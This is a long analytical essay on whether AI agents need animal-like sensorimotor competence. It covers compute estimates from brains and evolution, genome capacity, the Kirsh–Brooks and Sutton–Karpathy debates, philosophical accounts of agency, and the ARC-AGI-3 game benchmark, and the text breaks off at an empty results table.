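Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons instead of volume and got 10<sup>13</sup>. An even earlier estimate, based on switching operations, was 10<sup>12</sup>. Scaling from the retina is also in some tension with his own theory. If evolution has optimised vision much more than reasoning, a cubic centimetre of retina should do more useful work than the same volume of the tissue people reason with, so 10<sup>14</sup> is too high for the reasoning part.

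Erdil reached a similar figure from synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion of them, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and he counted each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the computing that goes into raising an adult is

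10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Developers measure the computing used to train a model in the same unit. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is already within the range. By the end of 2024, Erdil judged that the leading systems used at least as much computing as a brain and far more data. He inferred that the brain must have better algorithms for whatever it still does better. If so, faster chips alone won't produce capable agents. But the inference depends on treating all data as alike. A language model has read far more than any person, while a child has spent years acting and seeing what happens, and it isn't obvious which has had more of the data that matter for agency.

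### Where the neurons are

The number of neurons in the whole brain doesn't show whether people need more of the brain to pursue goals than to talk. The usual count comes from Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who in 2009 dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. Of about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Nearly all the other 70 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, but this doesn't show that moving is four times as hard as thinking.

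The elephant brain is a good reason not to use neuron counts as a measure of a problem's difficulty. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. If neuron counts measured difficulty, the elephant's cerebellum would be solving a problem nearly three times as hard as everything a human brain does. Most cerebellar neurons are small cells with only a few incoming connections, arranged in a regular pattern. Repeating this simple circuit adds many neurons, but the circuit only has to evolve once.

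The division between the two structures also poorly matches the division between old and new abilities, because the cortex handles sight, touch and movement as well as reasoning. The counts are also rough. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies whose average counts for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion, with differences of 100 per cent or more between individuals in each study.

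Comparisons with other primates are more useful. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has about the proportion of cortical neurons expected for a primate, and that some other primates have a higher proportion. Humans stand out in their total number of cortical neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes laboratory-grown tissue in which one phase of cell division lasts nearly five hours longer in human neuron-producing cells than in those of chimpanzees. It suggests that small changes in gene regulation may extend growth before birth and so explain part of the difference in brain size.

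This supports Brooks's view that the last stage was a small one for an animal that already had the rest. But it counts against the chronology premise. If people reason with more of the same tissue that apes use to see and plan, then natural selection was improving the tissue used for reasoning long before anyone reasoned about mathematics.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution could pass on information about building brains only through DNA. Each base pair has four possible values, so it holds two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which is close to the 375 megabytes you get by counting one bit per base pair. The difference doesn't matter to his argument, because a complete description of the brain's wiring would be much larger than either figure.

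Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the information needed to specify the brain's wiring with what the genome can hold. Specifying which of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, since 2<sup>37</sup> is a little over 10<sup>11</sup>. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

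The genome of a small enough animal has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has only about 91,000 entries, while its genome holds some 200 million bits. Human genes must instead contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience. Erdil concludes that evolution is a misleading analogy for training a neural network, in which a computer adjusts every connection directly. Evolution is more like the work of the researchers who decide what kind of network to build and how to train it. The brain's finished connections come mostly from learning within a lifetime.

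Zador accepts the same arithmetic but thinks learning explains much less. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. When deer mice of one species are raised by mothers of another, they still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, and that the rules in the genome are good enough to produce circuits that already work.

Zador, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues later tested whether a small genome could encode so much skill (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the first network's connections. When the genomic network had 322 times fewer parameters than the large one, the generated network got 94 per cent of digits right with no further training, compared with about 98 per cent for an ordinary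 trained network. With 1,038 times fewer, the generated network got 79 per cent, where guessing would get 10.

The head start only partly carried over to other tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from nothing. When the researchers tried the method on colour photographs, the generated networks began well but then improved no faster than networks starting from nothing. However, the first two of their nine layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, more than the same layers copied from an ordinary trained network did. Reusing the last two layers made learning worse than starting from nothing. So a small genome can carry particular skills, along with some features that are useful for related tasks. It is unclear how far this extends to animals, because the digit recogniser was compressed 1,000-fold, while the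 figure for a brain is 600,000-fold.

If Erdil is right, a single better learning method could make machines competent at many of the old abilities at once, perhaps suddenly. If Zador is right, animals begin life with many separate advantages, and engineers will have to build in each one or make up for it with extra training. In either case, the genome's small size doesn't make the problem easy. A short set of instructions can still be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination can take up to a million guesses.

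### Differences between people

The genome limits how much evolution could pass on, but it doesn't determine which abilities evolution optimised most. Erdil proposes that a highly optimised ability must be old and must have been very valuable for reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Basic communication is old but fails the second condition, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it communicate badly. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Erdil adds that more time helps only if a better design exists.

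Nobody can observe past selection directly, so he relies on his rule that small differences between people in an ability suggest a long history of selection for it. Long and strong selection should leave everyone close to the best design available. He compares the best performers with the median person after the same amount of training. The smaller the gap, the later machines should match the ability.

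Erdil and Barnett, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, discuss chess as an example of the opposite. On chess's Elo rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent. A middling club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800, so the club player should expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against the champion. Erdil estimates that bringing chess programs from the first level to the second took roughly 100,000 times as much computing, which means each tenfold increase added about 320 rating points.

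The two players' brains differ very little in size or energy use, but the champion plays as though he had 100,000 times the computing power. Erdil thinks this suggests that natural selection has done almost nothing to make brains good at chess. He says there is no such gap in sprinting.

That contrast depends partly on the units. The range in sprinting ability looks small in metres per second, but it is enormous on a scale built from wins and losses, because a champion sprinter would beat an ordinary runner about as reliably as a chess champion beats a club player. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how much extra computing or engineering a machine would need to go from the ordinary runner's level to the champion's, and the same for everyday planning. Erdil doesn't give these figures.

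Differences in practice are a bigger problem. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses Magnus Carlsen's ratings to show how fast a person can improve. He gained several hundred points between the ages of 13 and 21, with no change in his genes. A program gains 320 points from each tenfold increase in computing power, so his improvement was equivalent to at least one such increase. Most people have hardly studied chess, but nearly everyone has practised walking and handling objects every day since infancy, so some of the difference in variation must come from the difference in practice. Erdil's rule rightly compares people with equal training, but this is hard to do for everyday tasks such as running errands, because few people have never practised them.

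Some abilities vary little between people but are trivial for machines. Most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once, and few can manage twice as many without special training. By Erdil's rule, this should have been hard for machines to match, but a pocket calculator can do it. Erdil treats the rule as only one signal among many.

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, has published figures that offer a partial test of the idea that people differ less at an old ability like sight than at a board game. Image classifiers took 3 years to get from the level of untrained people to that of trained ones, whereas Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years for chess. These figures fit the idea, but the "untrained" people had been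 looking at things all their lives and lacked only practice with the test's categories, while the ranges for Go and chess begin with real beginners.

If the rule is right, it favours shorter forecasts, because a narrow range of human ability doesn't take long to cross. Chess programs played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took half a century to overtake the champions. With agency, by contrast, machines could remain worse than nearly everyone for a long time, then go from the level of a poor human assistant to that of an excellent one in a few years.

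*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) offers another sign of optimisation. Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks like those of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. He expects computers' speed advantage to keep shrinking as they take on work that brains do efficiently. His theory predicts this order, but searching documents and writing reports are not ancient abilities, and Deep Research may spend some of its time waiting for web pages to load.

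### The cost of replaying evolution

The transfer premise would be easiest to defend if engineers had no better method than natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to evolve intelligence again inside a computer. They counted neurons, on the assumption that the computer would have to simulate the animals' brains to find out which animals did well. If all 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive today had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times as fast as life, which is equivalent to simulating

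10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> neurons at ordinary speed.

The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second per neuron. The most detailed models take around 10<sup>10</sup>, and models that treat neurons in groups might need only one. The total is therefore between 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second.

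Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since it would allow each neuron only a thousandth of an operation a second. Correcting it strengthens their conclusion that another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of chips, would not be enough. They assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which gives about 15 tenfold increases in a century. The best supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so a century of this growth would reach about 10<sup>31</sup>. That is almost exactly their published lower bound, but 1,000 times short of the corrected one.

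Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in her 2020 report on AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it might take to train a transformative AI system by comparing it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Her lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does from birth to adulthood. Her evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, which she put at around 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a similar total. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so a year at 10<sup>34</sup> operations a second comes to 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

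Forecasters mostly use the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the computing needed. With that much computing, developers could in principle reproduce evolution's result by brute force, even if nobody finds a cleverer method. The limit isn't strict, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and because a single replay of evolution might well fail if Earth was lucky to produce intelligence.

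The two anchors are 16 to 18 orders of magnitude apart, and the more of that distance engineers have to cover, the stronger the transfer premise is. They have had to cover almost none of it for language, since GPT-3's training took no more computing than a human upbringing. That fits Moravec's view that language and reasoning are easy. But recognising objects by sight is one of the old abilities, and CLIP, an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021, took only about 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train. Labelling photographs is a small part of what animals do with their eyes, and training totals leave out decades of research and failed experiments. Even so, engineers got useful results in vision without a process comparable in scale to natural selection.

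### What engineers can skip

Natural selection is inefficient. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve, and goes largely into contests between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could avoid all this even if they chose to evolve their software. Shulman and Bostrom say the gain in efficiency could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

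Engineers can also use methods that evolution never had. Natural selection changes a brain's connections only indirectly, through the genes that guide its growth, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the connections themselves, many times a second, according to how each one contributed to an error. Engineers can also borrow solutions that have already evolved. Zador notes that the visual system partly inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector across a whole image. Finally, a machine can pass on everything it learns. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, while every customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated.

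Some of these shortcuts help more with some abilities than with others. Organisms evolved in the physical world, so evolution needed no simulation to test them. Engineers have to simulate an environment or wait for real machines to try things out. Simulating a chessboard or checking a step in a formal proof takes very little computation, but simulating a muddy field or an office full of people takes much more. When Shulman and Bostrom suggested saving computation with artificial environments, they had in mind abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, rather than fast reflexes or a highly optimised visual system. So the transfer premise may still be partly true for sensorimotor competence and for agency among people, because the testing they require is hard to skip.

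Jacob Cannell proposed a rival model in 2022 that makes no use of an ability's age. In his model, the capability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on the total computing it does while learning, which is the computing per step multiplied by the number of steps. He allows that better algorithms are sometimes necessary, but thinks computing is usually what holds progress back. For a honeybee he assumes a billion synapses, each working 100 times a second for the million seconds before the bee matures, which makes 10<sup>17</sup> operations. His other estimates include these:

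| Brain or AI system | Operations while learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Cat | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Raven | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| VPT, which plays the video game *Minecraft* | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Human | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The model reverses the order that Moravec and Brooks expected. In it, a cat's upbringing takes less than a hundredth of the computing used to train GPT-3, so machines as generally competent as a cat should have been feasible before machines that could write fluent prose. Cannell thought VPT might have reached the cat's level, since it could gather materials in *Minecraft* and craft diamond tools. But he ranked the systems largely by his own judgement, and VPT had help that cats don't get, because it learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing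 the game.

Cannell also argues that animals are born knowing little, because the genome is too small to hold much. But the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that a small genome can hold useful skills, so a cat may be born with much of what a network has to learn. Cannell attributes the slow progress of robots to the cost of their bodies and the weakness of the chips they can carry. Neither applies to software agents running in a data centre, so if they fall well behind language models that had the same amount of training, he will need another explanation.

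## Whether AI agents need the kind of agency animals have

One possible explanation is that acting well may depend on something every animal has and text does not supply. This is the agency premise. It is false if human action depends just as much on abilities that evolved recently, such as language and abstract reasoning. Even if the premise is true, it could matter little if engineers can match animal competence by starting from language. Some biologists and philosophers go much further and hold that only living things can be agents.

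### Reflexes, concepts and a pot of tea

Brooks held that moving, perceiving and surviving in a changing world are a necessary basis for intelligence. In his reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) takes Brooks to be claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms that people share with insects. For Kirsh, having the concept of red means recognising what red things have in common and being able to combine that idea with others, including ideas of things that are not in view. He allows that a machine might do this without internal word-like symbols, so his argument does not exclude neural networks.

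Kirsh thought Brooks was right about a lot of behaviour. He imagined an insect that feeds on sugar among slow predators, with separate routines for feeding, wandering, fleeing and stopping. A shape looming ahead triggers the stopping routine, which overrides the others. If the designer gets these connections right, the insect will seem to choose between several goals, although it never compares them or predicts anything.

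Some human activities work in nearly the same way. Placing a jigsaw piece correctly never makes another piece impossible to place, so once a player has learned which corners and edges to look for, she can choose each move from what she sees, without thinking ahead. Kirsh calls an activity "situationally determined" when the surroundings contain enough cues to determine each move.

Perception alone can guide pouring and stirring, but making tea for guests also involves decisions that depend on things the tea-maker cannot currently see. The tea-maker has to bring enough water, cups and biscuits for the people waiting in the parlour, and nothing in the kitchen shows how many there are. How to arrange the plates on the tray depends on how many more must fit, how well they stack and how steady the pile must be on the way.

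Kirsh grants that adding more routines and some memory works when what happens next follows simply from what the creature perceives now, but not when the future branches in complicated ways. The same kitchen may precede tea for two or tea for six, so a routine triggered by the sight of the kitchen will be wrong on one of those days. A designer could write a separate routine for each case, but five possible numbers of guests, four trays and three routes to the parlour already make 60 combinations. A person who understands "enough cups for the guests" needs only that one rule, and can also use it at a picnic.

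Kirsh applied similar reasoning to recovery from failure, which is part of agency. A radio repairer tries the standard fixes first. If they fail, she thinks about how a radio works and what could be causing the fault. The same symptom can need different repairs on different occasions, so she has to make a guess, test it and, if it's wrong, make another. A robot that responds to failure by trying a simpler behaviour can't do this.

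He also doubted that simple drives could manage competing desires. In what he calls the refrigerator model of desire, a robot opens the fridge and takes whatever satisfies its strongest need at that moment. Such a robot would never skip a dull breakfast for the sake of a five-course lunch.

Another of Kirsh's arguments has held up less well. He pointed out that a robot hand tuned to a red streak and a shiny curve could pick up Coke cans but probably not coffee cups, because its designer had built it around details of the can. Engineers now train networks that learn the relevant features, so they don't have to choose between building reflexes and building concepts by hand. Kirsh could reply that a network that treats cans and cups alike has learned something close to a concept, and that this was his point.

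Brooks and Kirsh can both be partly right about robots. Kirsh accepted that tea-making rests on reliable control of the hands, and denied only that such control could organize the whole activity. But software agents have the equivalent of pouring and stirring almost entirely built in, since a program can call a command to delete a file or send an email. Most of what remains is the planning and recovery that Kirsh thought required concepts, so his argument weakens the agency premise most for software. But it doesn't show that concepts are enough, because the models that got stuck in *Pokémon Red* and on web pages in early 2025 could have explained what a cave or a button was.

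Kirsh also suggested that the higher skills appeared so quickly because people, once they could talk, could pass on facts, rules and strategies much faster than genes can spread. If so, the short history of mathematics or navigation reflects a faster method of search and doesn't show that these skills were easy to find. This can't explain how quickly the capacity for language evolved, because that had to happen first.

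The phrase "animal competence" also covers very different animals. Kirsh was sure that chimpanzees have concepts and praying mantises do not, and he thought dogs might have rudimentary ones. Brooks's opponents could agree that AI agents need whatever a chimpanzee has. The more recent dispute is about how a machine could acquire it.

### Learning from experience or from text

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer", much as Moravec had described reasoning. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram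 Javed*, he raised language's share to 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence, though he based neither remark on a measurement.

Sutton's main objection to language models is that they have no goal. They are trained to predict what a person would write next, and he doesn't count this as a goal because predicting text does not change the world. Without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another. A squirrel that jumps for a bird feeder and misses learns that the jump was a mistake, but a model that imitates a person's description of jumping gets no such correction.

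Rewards in real life are often rare and late, and Sutton's answer to this is temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent. The machine keeps an estimate, *V*, of how well things will turn out from its current situation. After each action it calculates

reward received + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation).

A positive result reinforces the action. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, and taking a bishop raises the estimate to 65 per cent. It has received no reward yet, so the result is 0 + 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, and the program learns from the capture without waiting for the end of the game. (This leaves out the discount that programmers often apply to later rewards.) Sutton thinks someone building a company over ten years learns from intermediate progress in the same way.

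In his scheme, a complete agent also needs a policy for choosing actions, a way of perceiving its situation, and a "transition model" that predicts the result of each action. The agent can learn the transition model from everything it observes, which provides far more information than the reward alone.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed add another reason why no amount of preparation can replace such learning. Their big world hypothesis is that the world contains many other agents as complicated as the learner, so any model of it must be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adapting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. For example, a new assistant can't know before she starts how this client likes his reports. Language models normally stop changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before anyone uses them. Javed contrasts these models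 with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. Such people cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

Leaving training switched on is not enough, because a network that learns from one new example at a time tends to overwrite what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed want to give each weight its own learning speed, so that most of the network barely changes, and to keep adding units with random weights, so that the network does not lose the ability to learn. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", but he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop a solution, and were talking to investors at the time.

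Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks the industry has started in the wrong place. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn how the world behaves and predict what will happen next. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a system that can predict the result of an action can use those predictions to plan. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he believes building world models needs a new approach because data from cameras and other sensors are messier and harder to predict than language.

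LeCun and Sutton both want a machine to have a model of the consequences of its actions, and both think text is a poor source for that model, but they differ on how the machine should learn. Sutton wants it to learn throughout its life from its own actions and rewards. LeCun wants it to learn from video, audio and other records as well, so much of the learning could happen before the machine has done anything.

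In a talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun also said that no machine can do what a house cat does. In Seoul in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive after a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He concluded that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world had not. But the teenager has already had some 17 years of seeing and moving, in addition to whatever evolution gave her.

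Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, centres his reply to Sutton on this inheritance. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) uses the example of a newborn zebra, much as Zador used the colt that walks within hours. If the zebra began by twitching its muscles at random, the way an untrained reinforcement learner tries random actions, it would get nowhere. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give the network a reasonable starting point before it learns from rewards.

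In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy recalled OpenAI's Universe project, in which he tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse without starting from a language model. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and received too few rewards to learn. He now considers the attempt far too early, and notes that developers who train such agents today begin with a language model.

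A rough calculation shows how much an agent's knowledge before reinforcement learning matters. Suppose a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and each page offers 20 things to click. An agent clicking at random will succeed about once in 20<sup>10</sup> attempts, or once in 10 trillion. If reading about websites has taught it to choose correctly half the time, it will succeed about once in 2<sup>10</sup> attempts, or roughly once in 1,000, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

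In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) defends the same order of learning. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thinks they could not have done so without first training the models on human text. He cares less about whether a model of what people say should be called a "world model" than about whether it helps the system learn from real results. Sutton had already answered part of this in their interview, where he said that mathematics gives a machine the rules for getting from one step to the next, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

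Both sides cite the game of Go. AlphaGo began with records of human games, and AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was stronger. Sutton sees this as one of many cases where methods that relied on human knowledge eventually lost. Patel replies that AlphaGo already played better than any human, so starting from human data did not prevent success. Karpathy doubts that we can learn much from the example about agents in the real world, because Go is a small, closed game with fixed rules. He seems right, since neither program had to discover what a move would do to the board.

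The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton accepts that existing knowledge and new learning needn't conflict in principle, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could train a model as much as they liked in advance, provided it kept learning afterwards. Patel concedes that language models can't keep learning in this way and that general AI will need to, but he thinks engineers may be able to add the ability to existing models.

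Sutton's argument about goals works best against a model trained only to predict text. Once developers reward a model for writing code that passes a test, some of its actions are better than others by the standard he proposes. His argument about fixed weights still applies to that model, but it concerns learning more than agency. A person who can't form lasting memories after a brain injury can still notice that the kettle is broken and boil the water in a pan, but she would struggle to keep a new job. Fixed weights should likewise matter little in a task that lasts an hour and much more in one that lasts months, unless the model can make up for them with notes and the text it can process at once.

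This limitation also affects how general an agent can be. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) notes that laboratories train models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets, whereas people do not have to rehearse every program they might use. An agent that needs such rehearsal will do well on the tasks its developers foresaw. Karpathy raised a related concern with Patel, saying that agents do badly when they have to go beyond what is on the internet, perhaps because they rely too much on what they have memorised. He would like to remove some of that knowledge and keep the problem-solving methods learned with it.

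Animals evolved quickly once there was enough oxygen, but this supports a claim only about simple animals, not about Sutton's squirrel. Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution reached "squirrel intelligence" soon after there was enough oxygen, so the underlying method may be quite simple. If so, the abilities that evolved early would be the main thing AI needs without being especially hard to find. But squirrels appeared some 500 million years after the animals that swam in the Cambrian.

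It is also doubtful that a squirrel has most of what a useful agent needs. Patel raised with Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people cannot work out on their own how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Choosing the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely involve too many steps, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial-and-error learning. The addition may require little extra brain machinery, but copied knowledge is a large part of what an agent needs to do a job that people learned from other people, and text is a good source of it.

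### Goals of its own

Sutton, LeCun, Karpathy and Patel all assume that a properly built machine could be an agent. Some biologists and philosophers doubt this. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent's own activity must set it apart from its surroundings, so that the boundary doesn't depend only on an observer. The agent must actively influence its exchanges with those surroundings. It must also regulate these exchanges by its own norms, so that things can go well or badly for the agent itself.

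A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets these conditions. The sugar fuels the chemical processes that rebuild its membrane and other parts, including the ones that make it swim. If it goes too long without food, these processes stop and it dies. A thermostat also corrects its errors, but a householder chose its target of 20 degrees, and its existence doesn't depend on reaching that target. By this standard, a reinforcement-learning program is more like the thermostat, because a programmer wrote its reward function and a low score doesn't threaten its existence.

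The biologist Johannes Jaeger applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas people supply a program with its goals. He also argues that an organism's information is inseparable from its chemistry, while engineers keep software as independent of the hardware as they can. Organisms face a "large world" of mostly ill-defined problems, and an algorithm works in a small one where someone has already defined the problems. Jaeger concludes that AI can imitate agency but not possess it.

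On functional accounts, whether a system is an agent depends instead on what it does and how it does it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by trying to trace its circuits. On this view, it doesn't matter where that "want" came from. The standard is easy to meet, and Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and desires even to a thermostat, in a very minimal sense.

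Patrick Butlin sets stricter conditions for agency in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that reinforcement-learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, because they interact with an environment and learn to act in ways that bring about rewarded outcomes. Systems that also use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Sutton and LeCun want to build roughly this second kind of system. A functional account like Butlin's can therefore distinguish between AI systems, while the organism-based account classifies all of today's systems the same way.

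Suppose a program books a traveller's flight to a dinner, notices that a delay will make her miss her connection, and finds her a train that gets her there. On the organism-based account, the goal of reaching the dinner was hers, and the program was never an agent. But the account does not imply that the program will do worse at a given task because it isn't an agent. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player although they gain nothing by winning. A machine that cannot originate its own goals will depend on people to supply them, but a general-purpose agent only has to accept an ordinary goal and achieve it.

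Another premise is needed to get from the difference in kind to a prediction of failure. Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman propose one in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), which discusses affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer a creature. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. They argue that organisms keep discovering new uses, whereas an algorithm can only work with the possibilities built into it. If so, an algorithm should fail when success depends on an opportunity that its designers did not foresee.

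This claim is about performance and does not follow from the claim that machines lack goals of their own. A fixed set of building blocks can still produce new things. English has 26 letters, and people keep using them to write books that nobody foresaw. A program that can write and run other programs has a similarly open range of actions, though it may be bad at finding the useful ones. Researchers can test how well it finds them by putting it in a world its developers did not prepare it for.

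## Tests in games and simulated worlds the system has not seen

Video games are an easy source of unfamiliar worlds. Someone who picks up a new game without instructions has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and drop a theory when the result of a move contradicts it. An exam question tests much less of this, because the examiner has stated the problem and supplied what the candidate needs to solve it. Researchers can also give people and machines the same game and count how many moves each takes.

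The most direct test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In its two predecessors, the solver studied a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. Those puzzles did not respond to the solver, so they tested abstract reasoning but hardly tested agency.

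### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game then returns a new grid, or a short series of grids if something is moving, and waits for the next action. A language model starts with the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and directions on how to reply, but no explanation of what winning involves.

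One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to discover which coloured shape it controls, what happens when it meets a guard, and where it should go. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Each game must be hard enough that a program pressing buttons at random for a million moves does not beat any level after the first.

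Finishing a level slowly earns little credit. The score for each completed level is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took)<sup>2</sup>.

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4 per cent. The foundation stops the attempt at 50 actions. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total and the last is worth 6/21. The final score is the average across games. A system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 5 per cent.

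### How well people do

The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where they had one attempt at each game they were given. All ten people who tried one public game completed it, but only 2 out of 14 completed another. Across the 25 public games, the published results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and the private games are harder. Some people may have given up, since the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes and players were allowed at least 20.

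The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished it. A score of 100 per cent therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which most testers did not do. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Some players finished every level of a game and others finished none, a spread more like that in chess than in walking. Under Erdil's rule, differences this large make it doubtful that the games mainly test an ancient ability. Motivation could explain part of the spread, but the games probably still reward deliberate puzzle-solving more than an ordinary errand does.

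### Why one model has two scores

The scores below are for the 55 unpublished "semi-private" games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
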